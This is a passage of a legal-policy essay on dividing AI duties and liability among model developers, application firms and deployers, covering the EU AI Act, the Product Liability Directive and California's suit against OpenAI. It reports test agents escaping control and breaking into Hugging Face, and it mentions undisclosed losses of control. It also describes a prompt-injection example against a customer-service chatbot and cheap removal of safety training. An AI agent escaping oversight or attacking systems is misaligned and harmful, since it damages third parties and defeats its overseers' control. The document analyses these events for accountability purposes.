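|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | To firms that build on the model: its abilities, its limits and how to integrate it |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test accuracy and security, make human oversight possible | To deployers: instructions that cover the purpose, known risks and necessary oversight |
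| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise, keep logs for at least six months | To the provider: serious incidents and signs of new risks |

A chatbot that answers questions about phone bills is not high-risk, so its provider mainly has to make sure users know they are talking to a machine. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk, and the same firm would owe the full set of duties if it sold one. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that AI agents aren't necessarily high-risk. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, so a shopping agent that breaks into a stranger's server is still classified as a shopping tool.

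The Act mostly requires information to pass down the supply chain. The model developer must describe its model to the software firm, though it can protect trade secrets. A developer that releases a model under a free and open licence can skip most of this documentation unless the model is among the most powerful. The software firm has no general duty to tell the model developer what it has built, so a toymaker could comply with the Act's documentation rules without telling its model supplier that the product is for children.

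A firm takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose to one that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then give the firm the necessary information and technical help, unless the provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which it can do with one sentence in its terms.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

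The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that in June the Council of the EU gave final approval to amendments that delay them.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers |
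| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the listed areas |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

For 16 months, the Commission can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while the firm that turns the model into a recruitment tool has no high-risk duties yet.

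### A third of the original compute

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities could cause harm on a very large scale. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties.

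The compute threshold creates only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, which partly deals with the capable models that the threshold misses.

The Act says much less about firms that modify someone else's model. In July 2025 the Commission filled the gap with guidelines. A modifier becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the line is

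10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token, so 10<sup>25</sup> operations would train it on about 17 trillion tokens. At the same rate, ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold.

| Further training | Operations | Share of the one-third line |
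|---|---|---|
| 5.6 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | All of it |
| 300 million tokens | 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> | About 1/18,500 |
| 10 million tokens | 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> | About 1/550,000 |

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood roughly 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, and removing a model's refusals usually takes far fewer than ten million. A firm could therefore remove the safety training with too little compute to take on any of a model provider's duties, while a firm that spent 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations training the same model on geology would take on all of them.

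The Commission's motive was reasonable, since a firm can count its own compute but may not know how its fine-tuning has changed the model's behaviour, and a low threshold would cover thousands of small firms with harmless products. But the rule also gives odd results for the largest models. A firm modifying a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations could use 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, three times the systemic-risk threshold, and still be below the rule's threshold for modifiers. The criterion is only indicative under the guidelines, which don't bind the courts, so the Commission could depart from it in an extreme case.

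### Components and software in product liability

Under the European Parliament and Council's revised *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it commercially is liable as its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if other safety rules define it as such. Where those rules set no threshold, it must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also create a new hazard or increase the risk.

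A company that removed a model's refusals and sold the result could meet this test after a few hours of computing, but it might have a defence. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on the assumption that somebody would undo its safety training, so a company that modified the model could argue that OpenAI had foreseen the change. It is unclear whether a court would accept this argument, but it would be perverse if one firm's careful testing protected another from liability.

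The directive covers software whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. An injured person must show that the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect and that this caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

Suppose a talking toy bear explains to a five-year-old how to light a match, and the child is badly burned. The toymaker is liable for the whole bear, including any defective component. The AI model behind the bear's speech counts as a component even if it runs on a remote server, because the bear can't talk without it. The model's developer is therefore also liable if a defect in the model made the bear defective.

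The developer would probably reply that explaining matches is a good answer for an adult, and that the toymaker chose to put the model in a toy bear. The directive allows this defence, since a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product manufacturer's instructions.

If both firms are liable, the family can claim the full amount from either. The firm that pays can then try to recover a share from the other, but no contract between them can reduce what the family is owed. If the toymaker is outside the EU, the importer is also liable. If there is no importer or authorised representative in the EU, the company that warehouses and ships the toy is liable instead. A shop becomes liable if it can't name a responsible firm in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

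The directive also helps the family get evidence that only the firms have. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the burn, is likely. The firms can contest each of these presumptions.

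The directive's main weakness is that it does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. It covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A woman whose photograph Grok altered could not claim for the humiliation alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money.

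The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product, the company is liable for defects in the software and the original author is not. It is less clear how a court would treat open weights that a company gives away while selling access to the same model, since the directive also covers products that a business supplies for free as part of its commercial activity.

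According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, the directive took effect at EU level on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers only products placed on the market after the 2026 date, according to a European Parliament summary. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a product that is substantially modified, including by a software update, counts as new. An AI product whose model changes every few months may therefore soon come under the new rules.

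### What the California case tests

These laws would do little for Hugging Face, the site that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive, and the AI Act generally doesn't cover testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission is still investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks. California has turned to much older and more general laws.

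On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint counts about 700 agents and says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these incidents public.

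The first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public when it promised strict controls and constant oversight. A court could decide much of this claim by comparing what OpenAI said with what it did, without working out how safe a test should be.

The second claim, public nuisance, is more ambitious. It requires interference with a right that a community or a large number of people share, and OpenAI could argue that it harmed only one company, which has recovered. But according to the complaint, any service with an internet connection could be the next target, and the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments.

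OpenAI's spokesperson said California's suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also points to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. If other laboratories have the same problem, that is a good argument for a rule that covers them all, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

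*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) treats the case as a test of whether the safeguards were adequate. The case also tests whether a developer owes strangers any duty before it releases a product. It will probably do little to clarify how to divide duties between firms, because OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents and built the environment they escaped from.

The penalties could be small. California seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be

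80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

It would be far higher if the court counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement. The orders California wants probably matter more, since they could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The case is only weeks old, and the state has not yet proved any of its allegations.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

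*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how regulating only the application developer can make products less safe than no rule at all. A legislator might choose this approach to avoid such disputes, since the application developer knows what the product is for.

Their mathematical model has three players: a regulator, a firm that creates a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular market. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either firm or both. The general-purpose firm moves first and chooses how much to invest in safety and performance. The specialist then improves on both. The firms bargain in advance over how to share the revenue.

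A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the result arises. It leaves out performance and assumes that the two firms split revenue equally. Each unit of safety adds €8 million to revenue, so each firm receives €4 million. A firm that adds *x* units spends *x*<sup>2</sup> million euros on them. Its profit from them is therefore 4*x* − *x*<sup>2</sup> million euros, which is highest at two units. Without a rule, each firm adds two units, and the product has four in total.

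Now the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 3.5, which is lower than the level it already reaches. The model developer realises that it can do no safety work, because the application developer will have to make up the difference or leave the market. The model developer earns less revenue but saves the whole cost of that work.

| Rule | Safety added by model developer | Safety added by application developer | Total | Model developer's profit | Application developer's profit |
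|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | €12 million | €12 million |
| Product must reach 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | €14 million | €1.75 million |
| Model must reach 2.5 and product 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | €13.75 million | €13.75 million |

The application developer works harder than before, but the product is less safe. In this example, a requirement below 3 would change nothing. A requirement of 4.5 would make the product safer, but the application developer would do nearly all the work.

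Rules that bind both firms can leave everyone better off. Each firm normally invests too little in safety because it pays the full cost of its own work and receives only half the benefit. If the law guarantees that the other firm will contribute too, both can gain from investing more.

In practice, an application developer might bargain for more of the revenue to cover its extra work. Laufer and colleagues include this bargaining and still find that weak rules backfire across a wide range of settings. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer explains that a "weak" rule sets a minimum at or below the level the firms would have reached anyway, and that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. The most doubtful assumption in my example is that buyers pay more for a safer product. Where buyers can't tell which product is safer,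 as with most parents in a toy shop, neither firm does much voluntary safety work that it could cut.

Under the AI Act, the developer of a model below the systemic-risk threshold mostly has to write documentation. From December 2027, a firm that uses such a model in a high-risk system will have to meet safety requirements. The developer could then leave more of the safety work to that firm, especially if the requirements prove undemanding.

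### A voluntary division

Firms can also agree among themselves how to divide duties. In May 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, approved the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). The framework divides an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. Its central principle is that each component should have "exactly one accountable party".

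The framework's main example is a customer-service chatbot that reveals personal data after an attacker types instructions that override its own. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting it. The cloud provider is accountable for keeping the damage from spreading to its other customers. The application developer should have checked the input and kept the chatbot from accessing the data. The company that uses the chatbot had to decide which data were sensitive and plan for incidents.

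This division is more practical than anything in the AI Act, which doesn't say who should secure a phone company's database against the company's own chatbot. A customer could copy the division into its contracts before buying anything, and after an incident each firm would know what to investigate.

But keeping to one accountable party is hard. For the safety of an agent's tools, CoSAI itself gives the agent platform "primary" responsibility and the application developer "supporting" responsibility. Reed and colleagues also warn of risks that arise when several firms' technologies interact, like Neumann and Singh's cascades, and that don't belong to any one component. The framework has no penalties, and it can't bind a victim who never signed a contract with any of the firms.

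### Control or joint liability

Reed and colleagues argue for dividing legal duties according to what each firm contributed to a risk, what it knew and controlled, and what it could have prevented. The firm that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible. But it can't repair a model without access to the model's internals, and punishing it for hidden faults in the model mainly encourages it to buy insurance. Microsoft funded the research, although the proposal would give suppliers like Microsoft more duties.

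*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) applies similar reasoning to compensation. It argues that because people choose a model's objective, training data, users and safeguards, a court can trace those choices and give each firm a share of the liability. Courts have begun to address parts of this problem. One US court treated an entire AI chatbot as a product, and another, in *Mobley v Workday*, allowed a claim that the vendor of a recruitment tool had acted as the employer's agent. Hilbert acknowledges that nobody has settled how to calculate the shares when many firms build one system.

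That is a serious problem for a victim, who would have to reconstruct a supply chain that its own members can't fully see. Suppose a product causes €100,000 of damage, the application developer is 80% responsible and the model developer 20%, and the application developer has gone bankrupt.

| Rule | Model developer pays | Victim goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm pays only its share | €20,000 | €80,000 |
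| Joint liability | €100,000 | Nothing |

Joint liability also gives a large supplier a reason to find out what its customers are doing. If OpenAI had expected to pay for harm caused by the Kumma teddy bear, it might have tested the toy before a consumer group did.

One objection is that a firm that is 20% at fault pays all the damages. A model developer might respond by refusing to supply small firms, or by making them promise to cover its losses, though that promise would be worth little if they went bankrupt. A developer of open weights can't do either, because it often doesn't know who its customers are. A small application developer might also take less care if it expects a rich co-defendant to pay.

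On balance, it makes sense to assign duties to prevent harm according to what each firm controls, and to compensate victims through joint liability. Regulators can then require each firm to do what only it can do, and an injured person doesn't have to wait while the firms argue about their shares of liability. The Product Liability Directive already handles compensation this way, and its defence for component makers protects a model developer whose customer alone caused the defect.

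The remaining dispute in Europe is about the losses the directive leaves out. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over carelessness, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links renewed interest in such a law to recent incidents with AI agents, some of which happened during testing. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law on 22 October 2026. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development. Sam Altman has also suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

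Arba Kokalari, who led the Parliament's work on the 2026 amendments for the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. There is a case for seeing how those rules work before adding more. But the Act gives victims no right to compensation, so even perfect enforcement would not repay someone who lost their savings because of a faulty agent.
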